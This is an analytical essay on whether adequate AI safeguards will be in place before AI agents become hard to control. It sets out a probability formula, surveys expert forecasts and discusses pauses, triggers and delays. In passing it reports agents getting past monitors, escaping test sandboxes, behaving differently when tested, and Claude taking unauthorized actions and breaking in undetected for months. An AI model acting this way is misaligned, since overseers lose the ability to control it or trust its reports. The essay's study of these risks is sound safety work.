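They suggest two ways forward, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, though Lindsey's finding about poor generalisation is discouraging. Or people could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that they can check, but this doesn't yet solve the problem of evidence that shares the same flaws.

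Shah could reply that safety researchers don't have to solve the problem of superintelligence all at once. If they work on the next few models, they will soon find out whether many of their predictions were right. Capabilities research also involves judgements that are slow to check, such as which new direction to pursue. Both points are fair, and they narrow the gap between safety and capabilities research. Some of the gap remains because a mistaken idea about safety can produce a model that looks safe, whereas mistakes in capabilities research usually result in a worse model.

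Whether safety research keeps pace probably depends on the kind of safeguard. A company can test a monitor by planting violations, or a virtual machine by having agents try to escape, and either test gives AI researchers a score to improve. Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely mainly on this kind of evidence in the medium term when it argues that Gemini is safe to use inside the company. AI could speed up work on these safeguards nearly as much as it speeds up capabilities. Research into whether a very capable agent has good intentions will be harder to speed up, and people will need it most once agents can get past the monitors.

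### Governance may not speed up

Shah does not expect everything to keep pace. He told Wiblin that good outcomes also depend on governance, which needs quite different skills from machine learning research. An AI system that excels at designing experiments may be of little help in writing a workable law or getting rival governments to agree on one.

He also doubts that people who work on governance will want the help. They do not seem to him as eager as capabilities researchers to use AI to work faster. If he had to change careers, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices.

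Their caution is partly justified, since officials who relied on AI to regulate AI would need a way to check its advice. They could still use it for work that is easy to verify, such as comparing a company's safety report with its earlier promises or drafting technical standards. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because such standards were late.

Other delays have little to do with how fast anyone can think. Legislators have to win votes, companies need notice before a rule applies, and countries have to decide whether to trust each other. If AI doubles the speed of research and a law still takes three years to pass, AI will advance as much in that time as it once would have in six years. Even if safety research keeps up, there may be no law requiring anyone to use the safeguards it produces.

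## How to estimate which will come first

Safety research, laws and company practice all affect when safeguards will be ready, and nobody knows how fast any of them will progress. Most people who follow the subject still have rough guesses, and a short formula can turn those guesses into a probability that safeguards will come first. The formula shows what the guesses imply and which of them matter most, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

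### A formula for two uncertain dates

Let S be the number of years until adequate safeguards are in use, and C the number of years until AI agents are hard to control. Each needs a median estimate, s for S and c for C, which the true number of years is equally likely to be above or below.

Each also needs a measure of uncertainty. A project with a median of four years might take eight years longer than that, but it can't take eight years less, so the uncertainty is lopsided. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, has this shape. The spreads a and b are the standard deviations of the logarithms of S and C. A spread of 0.7 means roughly a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of two of the median (e^0.7 ≈ 2), which is between two and eight years if the median is four.

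The last input, r, is the correlation between the two logarithms and runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the things that bring dangerous agents sooner also bring safeguards sooner, as when AI speeds up all research, and negative if those things delay safeguards, as commercial pressure might.

The probability that safeguards come first is then:

P(S before C) = Φ( ln(c/s) / √(a² + b² − 2rab) )

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The formula works because safeguards come first whenever ln S − ln C is below zero. If the two logarithms are jointly normal, that difference also follows a bell curve, centered at ln(s/c), and its standard deviation is the square root in the formula.

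Take s = 6, c = 4, a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and r = 0. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The logarithm of 4/6 is about −0.41 and the square root is about 1.06, so the answer is Φ(−0.38), or about 35%.

If r is 0.5 instead, the probability that safeguards come first falls to about 30%. When the two dates tend to move together, chance is less likely to reverse their expected order, and here agents were expected to become hard to control before safeguards were built. With r back at 0 and s cut from six years to three, the probability rises to about 61%. The medians affect the result only through their ratio, so halving both s and c changes nothing.

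Wider uncertainty moves the estimate towards 50%. Doubling both spreads moves the 35% to about 42% and the 61% to about 55%. Halving them instead gives 22% and 71%. Someone who says that nobody can predict any of this should therefore not be confident either way about whether safeguards will come in time. But an estimate near 50% may reflect only wide spreads, so it helps to ask a forecaster for the medians as well.

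### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats safeguards as either adequate or not, although partial safeguards may be enough to protect people if adequate ones arrive soon after dangerous agents do. In the first example, safeguards arrive after dangerous agents about 65% of the time. They take more than twice as long as the agents in about 39% of all cases, and are late by a smaller factor in about a quarter. The harm agents do could differ enormously between these two groups.

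It also assumes a single developer. Suppose two companies each have an independent 61% chance of getting safeguards in place before AI agents become hard to control. The probability that both succeed is about 37%. If the companies share methods or face the same law, their results will be more alike, and the probability that both succeed will be closer to 61%.

Using a lognormal distribution also means assuming that safeguards arrive eventually. If there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever find adequate ones, the 35% is multiplied by 0.8 and falls to 28%. Allowing for some chance that agents never become hard to control raises the estimate.

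People may also read the forecast and change what they do, which the formula can't represent. That problem needs a different kind of forecast.

### What forecasters expect

Many people have published dates for AGI, but far fewer have forecast loss of control, and almost nobody has given a date for adequate safeguards. The available forecasts therefore mostly help with estimating c, the date when agents become hard to control. AGI dates are only a rough substitute for c, since agents could become hard to control before they can do most human work, or stay controllable for some time afterwards.

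The largest academic survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on which question they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast moved by more than 69 years when the survey asked about full automation of labour instead of machines that can do every task. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the gap suggests that many researchers did not have a consistent view of the future.

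The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with very good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. To meet the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a system had to be on sale to the public and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a person would cost.

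The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so the experts' forecasts reach an overall 50% chance closer to the late 2050s.

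Those quartiles, which are 13 and 39 years from 2026, also give a spread for the formula. The natural logarithm of 39/13, divided by 1.35 (the distance between the quartiles of a standard bell curve), is about 0.8, so the spread of 0.7 in the example was not unusually wide.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a small conference in early 2026. Their median date was 2033 for AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents would have given an earlier date if the question had left out physical work.

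Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a date that is nearer still. In October 2026 he said he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier that year his range was three to five years, though reports of his previous figures differ. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His test would be to train it only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

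Shane Legg, his co-founder, has changed his forecast very little. At the end of 2011 he gave even odds of AI about as smart as humans by 2028, and he repeated this to Dwarkesh Patel more than a decade later, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* recounts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he more recently gave the same odds and date for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. It also reports that he expects full AGI, which could also do things such as devise new scientific theories, three to six years later.

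Legg's forecast looked eccentric in 2011 and looks reasonable now, which counts in his favour. But a single event can't show that a 50% forecast was right, and it is unclear whether the original forecast was about minimal or full AGI. That difference of three to six years matters a lot when c may be only four.

The next table uses each group's AGI date as c, counted from 2026, and keeps the other illustrative inputs (s = 6, a = 0.8, b = 0.7, r = 0).

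| Whose date | 50% date for AGI | c in years | Chance that safeguards come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2028 to 2029 | 2.5 | 21% |
| AI safety leaders | 2033 | 7 | 56% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 2047 | 21 | 88% |
| Experts on the institute's panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 | 90% |

People who agree completely about safeguards could therefore put the chance anywhere from about one in five to nine in ten. The table probably exaggerates the difference, because slower AI progress would also mean less AI help with safety research, so s might be longer than six years. The table still explains why arguments about safeguards so often turn into arguments about AGI dates.

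### Forecasts of the outcome

Some surveys ask for the probability of a very bad outcome instead of asking for dates. One question in the 2023 survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The safety leaders gave a median of 25% for a similar outcome before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

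Estimates depend heavily on who answers. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to work on AI safety or attend a conference about it, and one critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. A researcher who ignored the invitation to the 2023 survey said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it might attract junior people or those keen to have their voices heard. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that most respondents are probably not doing a careful risk analysis, which a good response rate can't fix.

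Respondents also disagree about what disempowerment means. One safety leader would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and did not assume that it would be bad. Because these two respondents use the term differently, their answers can't sensibly be averaged.

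The medians also don't show how unsure individuals are. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that in January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Both men are known for expecting AI to advance quickly.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of more concrete harms, collected in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public said 35%. Assuming that such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters thought it was as likely as not to come by 2035. These forecasts give some support to expecting serious accidents before any final loss of control. However, the forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks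 and errors in critical infrastructure, and an event of that size might not teach anyone how to control agents.

One survey question was closely related to safeguards. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. So a government can intervene in ways the question doesn't cover, and blocking a release is much easier than having adequate safeguards.

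An earlier question from the same panel shows how a survey answer can be misreported as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

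### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to expect AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but readers would have predicted well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

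The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

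Another forecast was nearly met before the survey had closed. In spring 2026 the institute's experts predicted that by December the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Guessing halfway was sensible in early 2025, and it could be sensible again if progress speeds up for a reason that might not last.

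These errors are a reason to choose a smaller c. Cutting it from four years to three lowers the estimate in the first example from 35% to about 26%. But the record covers a short and unusually fast period, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. When agents become hard to control depends on what they can do outside tests and how much people let them do, so it may be later than test scores suggest.

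Safeguards are probably harder to forecast than capabilities, because companies and governments have to adopt them. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Extrapolating from past data worked well for computing power, but there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for Congress. This is a reason to give the estimate for safeguards a wider spread than the one for capabilities, as the example does.

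Forecasters do better on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which events generally happened about as often as forecasters predicted. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which is discouraging for using the same methods to forecast loss of control.

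### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avert them, as if everyone were going to sleepwalk into the danger. This error, which he called sleepwalk bias, would make forecasts too gloomy. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the year 2000 computer problem.

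Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it. People also confuse warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts, with predictions, which take people's actions into account. "Agents will escape our control by 2030" could be either. Someone who means it as a warning may believe the real chance is quite low, because they expect others to act on it.

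The confusion can help the person raising the alarm. Most people know that dangers usually prompt action, so a warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts is easy to ignore. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening. Schubert thought this might be why people make such predictions, even though the predictions help prevent the disaster.

His examples are all disasters that didn't happen, so they can't show how often people act in time. Many people foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, but neither was prevented. Testing the idea would take a fair sample of old warnings, including those that came true, and nobody seems to have collected one.

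Schubert called sleepwalk bias one consideration that others might outweigh, and said that people who study existential risk may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected. He also thought it would be dangerous to relax because of the bias, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. In a later note, he said that sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see the disaster in time or can't act once they do. Many people who expect humans to lose control of AI think both conditions hold.

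### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people may respond to AI too late even when the evidence is in front of them. He cites an experiment in which smoke began to fill a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. His explanation is that people worry more about looking foolish than about wasting effort.

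Yudkowsky thought that AGI would come with no signal that works like a fire alarm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but nobody is embarrassed to leave when it sounds, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He added that important technologies often seem decades away, even to experts, five years before they arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

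One reader replied on the discussion site MetaFilter that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Real examples of both patterns are easy to find. The argument about embarrassment doesn't depend on them, but it is now partly out of date. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers supported the July 2026 letter, most of them by name. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who worries about AI no longer looks foolish. But a fire alarm also tells people to leave the building, and AI researchers have no equally simple instruction to follow.

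Schubert and Yudkowsky could both be right, because people may work very hard to avert a disaster once they agree that it is coming and still start too late. Agreement was easier for the year 2000 problem because its date was certain.

When people do start, they usually take longer than they expect, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 55, about 1.6 times as long. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems have slipped by a similar factor. Past projects of a similar kind are therefore a better source for s than a developer's own schedule. The history of government responses to other hazards suggests that years to decades would not be unusual.

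Optimism bias is a related error in which people think they are less likely than their peers to suffer a misfortune such as illness or divorce. A developer with this bias might accept that AI agents will break out of another developer's systems but doubt that they will break out of its own.

These errors can offset each other. If people react to the danger much more strongly than a forecaster expected, and s falls from six years to three, the chance that safeguards come first rises from 35% to 61%. If the larger effort then overruns by as much as the students' theses did, s becomes 4.9 years and the chance falls back to about 42%. The two corrections may differ in size, so it is better to estimate each one than to assume that they cancel.

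### Forecasting what happens if people act

A prediction of disaster can frighten people into preventing it. Suppose the chance that safeguards come too late is 65% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough extra work to lower the true chance by 0.4 points. A forecaster who publishes 65% will bring the true chance down to 39%. Publishing 39% instead would alarm people less, so the true chance would be about 49%.

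The forecaster can still be accurate by publishing 46%, because people then respond just enough to make the true chance 46%. A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that an accurate forecast must exist as long as the response changes smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist if the response changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, a government might ignore any forecast up to 50%, leaving the true chance at 65%, but respond to any higher forecast with strict rules that cut the true chance to 20%. In that case, no published forecast would be accurate.

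*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making a separate forecast for each way that people might respond. This lets someone warn about what will happen if nobody acts without having to pretend that nobody will. With the same spreads as before and no correlation, a set of illustrative forecasts might look like this:

| What people do | s | c | Chance that safeguards come first |
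|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6 | 4 | 35% |
| Put more people and computers into safety research | 4.5 | 4 | 46% |
| Slow capabilities enough to add two years | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Both | 4.5 | 6 | 61% |

The overall chance is the average of the chances in the table, weighted by the probability of each response. If the four responses have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, the overall chance is about 45%. Keeping the inputs separate lets readers see which ones they disagree about. A sceptic about governments can change those probabilities and leave the rest of the table as it is, and someone who thinks that slowing AI would also slow safety research can raise s in the third and fourth rows.

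Many of the best-known estimates are conditional, although people often repeat them without the condition. Shah's 90% was conditional on longtermists doing nothing more, and the AI Futures Project gave separate takeover risks for development at full speed and development under careful rules. In September, Semafor quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but he later gave his coin-flip estimate only for development at full speed. The Harvard audience's question included the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to picture a world where nobody intervenes. Hassabis warned in October of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raise their standards. If they raise their standards and no incident happens, that shouldn't count as a failed prediction.

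The Forecasting Research Institute has used this method to ask about the speed of AI progress. Its experts gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures first. Asking the same people to estimate the risk with and without those measures would show how much of their disagreement is about technology and how much is about governments.

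Conditional forecasts are harder to check. If Congress passes a law to slow AI, nobody will find out whether the forecast for a world without the law was right. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. These systems would make it easy to produce a table like the one above for hundreds of possible policies, but for now people would have little evidence about whether to trust the numbers.

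## When to act if the date is unknown

Even a good estimate of which date comes first doesn't settle when to act. The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei used to explain why policy is slow, makes that decision hard. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the dilemma in 1980. He wrote that by the time a technology's harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

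Technologies become slow to control because people build other things around them. Collingridge thought this problem was worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has the heavy spending and specialised infrastructure, in the form of data centres. But a company can withdraw or retrain a model much faster than a country can replace its power stations, as long as nobody has published the model's weights.

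*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

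Collingridge expected a technology's harms to become clear as it spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, gives the usual reason, that many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale. Waiting may teach people less than they expect about AI agents, because agents can behave differently when they are being tested.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to calculate what waiting is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry reached similar results that year. People can develop preserved land later, but they can't undo the development. Preserving the land for now therefore has extra value, because they may learn something that changes their minds. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines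 it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a dam would be worth 20 more than the valley it floods if the valley is ordinary, but 10 less if the valley contains a rare species. Both are equally likely, so building now is worth 5 on average. If a year of study would settle the question, waiting is worth 10 on average, because people would then build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is better if the delay reduces its value by less than 5, even though building now is also worthwhile on average.

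If the delay causes a loss of 2, the information is still worth 5, but waiting is worth only 3 more than building now. Traeger (2014) shows how these two values are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. People who argue for waiting sometimes count the value of the information but forget the loss from delay.

In arguments about AI, "waiting" can mean letting companies continue, as when a government delays requiring a safeguard, or holding back, as when a company delays training a more capable agent. If losing control would be permanent, training the agent is more like building the dam than requiring the safeguard is. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then supports delaying the agent, and it supports delaying the safeguard only if the safeguard is also hard to undo.

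### A safeguard that may come too late

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and waiting will reveal whether it is. If it is real, people can still add the safeguard in time with probability q.

Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is, it costs 10 when people add the safeguard in time and 100 when they don't, so the expected cost of waiting is:

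0.2 × (10q + 100(1 − q))

The expected loss from waiting is less than 10 only if q is above about 56%. Waiting avoids an unnecessary expense of 10 in four cases out of five, saving 8 on average. But it adds 90 to the loss whenever the danger is real and the safeguard comes too late.

For a safeguard that costs k, a possible loss of L and a probability p that the danger is real, waiting is better if q is above (L − k/p) / (L − k). The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

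| Cost of the safeguard | Possible loss | Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 100 | 20% | 79% |
| 15 | 100 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 89% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 96% |

Someone who thinks a huge loss is fairly likely should wait only if they are almost certain they can act later. But someone who puts the chance of danger at 1% or less should wait whatever q is, even if the possible loss is 1,000. People who think loss of control is a fantasy are therefore not reckless, given their beliefs, to oppose expensive safeguards.

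The case for waiting is stronger if nobody yet knows which safeguard will work. If a safeguard chosen now has an 80% chance of working, with no second try, and one chosen later would certainly work, the q needed to justify waiting falls from 56% to 33%. If the early safeguard has only a 50% chance, buying it has no net benefit, because it costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 10. This is roughly why Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, and the EU had similar trouble with its rules for high-risk uses.

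The case for waiting is weaker if waiting might not reveal the danger. Suppose people would have an 80% chance of adding the safeguard in time once they knew of the danger, but their tests detect only 60% of real dangers. Then q, their overall chance of adding it in time, is only 48%, which is low enough that they should act now. Anthropic took months to find some of its models' break-ins, so a high estimate of q needs a good reason.

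### Buying the option to act later

People can also raise q. If q is 40%, waiting has an expected loss of 12.8, compared with 10 for acting now, so acting now is better. If preparation raises q to 80%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 5.6, which is 4.4 less than from acting now. Preparation is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 4.4.

Collingridge doubted that people could predict a technology's effects, so he advised keeping several options available and preferring decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who should have a say, and that question is also unsettled for AI.

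In their July letter, employees of frontier developers called for preparing the tools to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project suggests more specific steps. Companies could start by spending 5 to 20% of their computing power on safety research and publishing the results, so that they gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety research. Governments could also choose outside auditors in advance and agree on what access the auditors would have. The project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make it cheaper and more effective.

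### Whether a safeguard can be undone

The driver in Häggström's fog loses almost nothing by stopping the car, but people who oppose a pause think that society would lose much more by stopping AI and might be unable to start it again.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says the fear of losing AI's benefits forever through regulation is badly out of proportion. She argues that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares people who raise this objection to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.

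The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against pausing AI development. On this view, recent AI progress depends on a wave of investment, and a pause would break the momentum and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period when money for AI is scarce. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

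The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when companies have bought equipment that is useful for only one thing. In the worked example, suppose the safeguard has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible and doing a further 100 of harm. Its expected cost then rises from 10 to 15, and the minimum q that justifies waiting falls from 56% to 29%.

This matters for a worldwide halt with no agreed way to end it, but much less for a monitor or a restriction on internet access, which a company can remove in an afternoon. Laws fall in between, and lawmakers can reduce the problem by giving them an expiry date.

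### Triggers agreed in advance

People who disagree about whether to act now may still agree on what would change their minds. Bengio and colleagues call such agreements "if-then commitments", and the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies are examples. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, would have all frontier developers pause certain research if tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model.

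A trigger is useful only if people can measure it while there is still time to respond. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs another three months to install a safeguard. At METR's faster estimate, the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months. If a test finds agents just below the trigger, task length could grow almost threefold (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8) in the six months before the safeguard is ready. If agents become dangerous at a certain task length, the company should set the trigger at about a third of that length. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' policies differ in how much margin they leave and how often they test.

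The measurement should also be hard to dispute. As of late 2025, xAI used scores on public benchmarks, which are easy to check but stop being useful within a few years. Anthropic's threshold for automated research measures something closer to the real danger but is much harder to check.

A trigger also needs a stated response, someone with authority to carry it out, and a condition for ending it. *We're not ready*, an essay, suggests that a pause should end once people know how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and that another should begin before they go beyond that point. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale after the incidents of summer 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security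 criteria that each reassigned team had to meet. It also paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation.

Without a shared trigger for action, companies can draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some work too.

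### How triggers fail

A trigger for action can fail if tests show too late that AI has reached it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its staff's median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. But it warns against simply waiting for the milestone, because by the time everyone agreed that AI had reached it, AI might already have passed a more dangerous one, or the government might have changed its mind.

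Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when competition made the promise harder to keep. A threshold set in law would be harder to change, but people could still argue about whether a model had reached it.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a related criticism of promises to pause if other companies do. Such promises look easier to obtain than a pause, but they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies rarely do. Irving prefers that one company pause first, on terms that suit its own structure, and resume if the others don't follow. That company wouldn't have to interpret ambiguous evidence before pausing.

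The same approach would help with dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which is a better rule than waiting for proof. In the worked example, the safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so if people have only one chance to add it, they should do so whenever the danger is more than 10% likely. A trigger of more than 50% would be far too high.

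### What a delay is worth

Delaying dangerous agents can give people time to finish safeguards, but the measure that causes the delay often lasts much longer than the delay itself. Lifland estimates, for example, that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the six weeks, and the training run can use what they learned when it starts in January.

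Waiting periods have a similar weakness. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study the waits Amodei proposed. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one held back.

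*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research and moving the rest to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by a year. They want governments to use that year to agree on more lasting measures.

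The formula for which date comes first can turn these delays into probabilities. The next table uses the formula's first example, where the median is six years for safeguards and four years for agents that are hard to control, and adds each delay to the four years.

| Measure | Delay to dangerous agents | Chance that safeguards come first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.1% |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 35.2% |
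| 14-day wait | 37 days | 36.0% |
| A full stop for six weeks | 6 weeks | 36.1% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 38.1% |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | 1 year | 43.2% |
| Any measure that gains two years | 2 years | 50.0% |

The inputs are illustrative, so the decimals serve only to make small differences visible. The delays also refer to slightly different milestones. The differences in scale are still informative. Six extra weeks would raise the chance by about one percentage point, and two or three days by less than a tenth of a point.

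A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that safeguards come too late justifies a delay if the loss from late safeguards would be more than a hundred times the cost of the delay. Many people would accept that this is true of a six-week stop if they thought humans would permanently lose control. For a delay of two or three days, the loss would have to be well over a thousand times the cost.

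Anthropic's safety work during the delay may matter more than the delay itself. If its extra work on security and alignment brought adequate safeguards forward by six weeks, the chance that they arrive in time would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly ten times the increase from the delay. One company probably can't do that for the whole industry, but a tenth of that improvement would match the effect of the delay.

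*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports the idea that safety work can matter more than delay. In its economic model, a company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving some from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. This shift does not change when new capabilities arrive. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

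These results depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan also finds that companies lose little by committing computing power to safety before they know how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. This exception could matter, because Shah thinks safety and capabilities research are nearly the same work.

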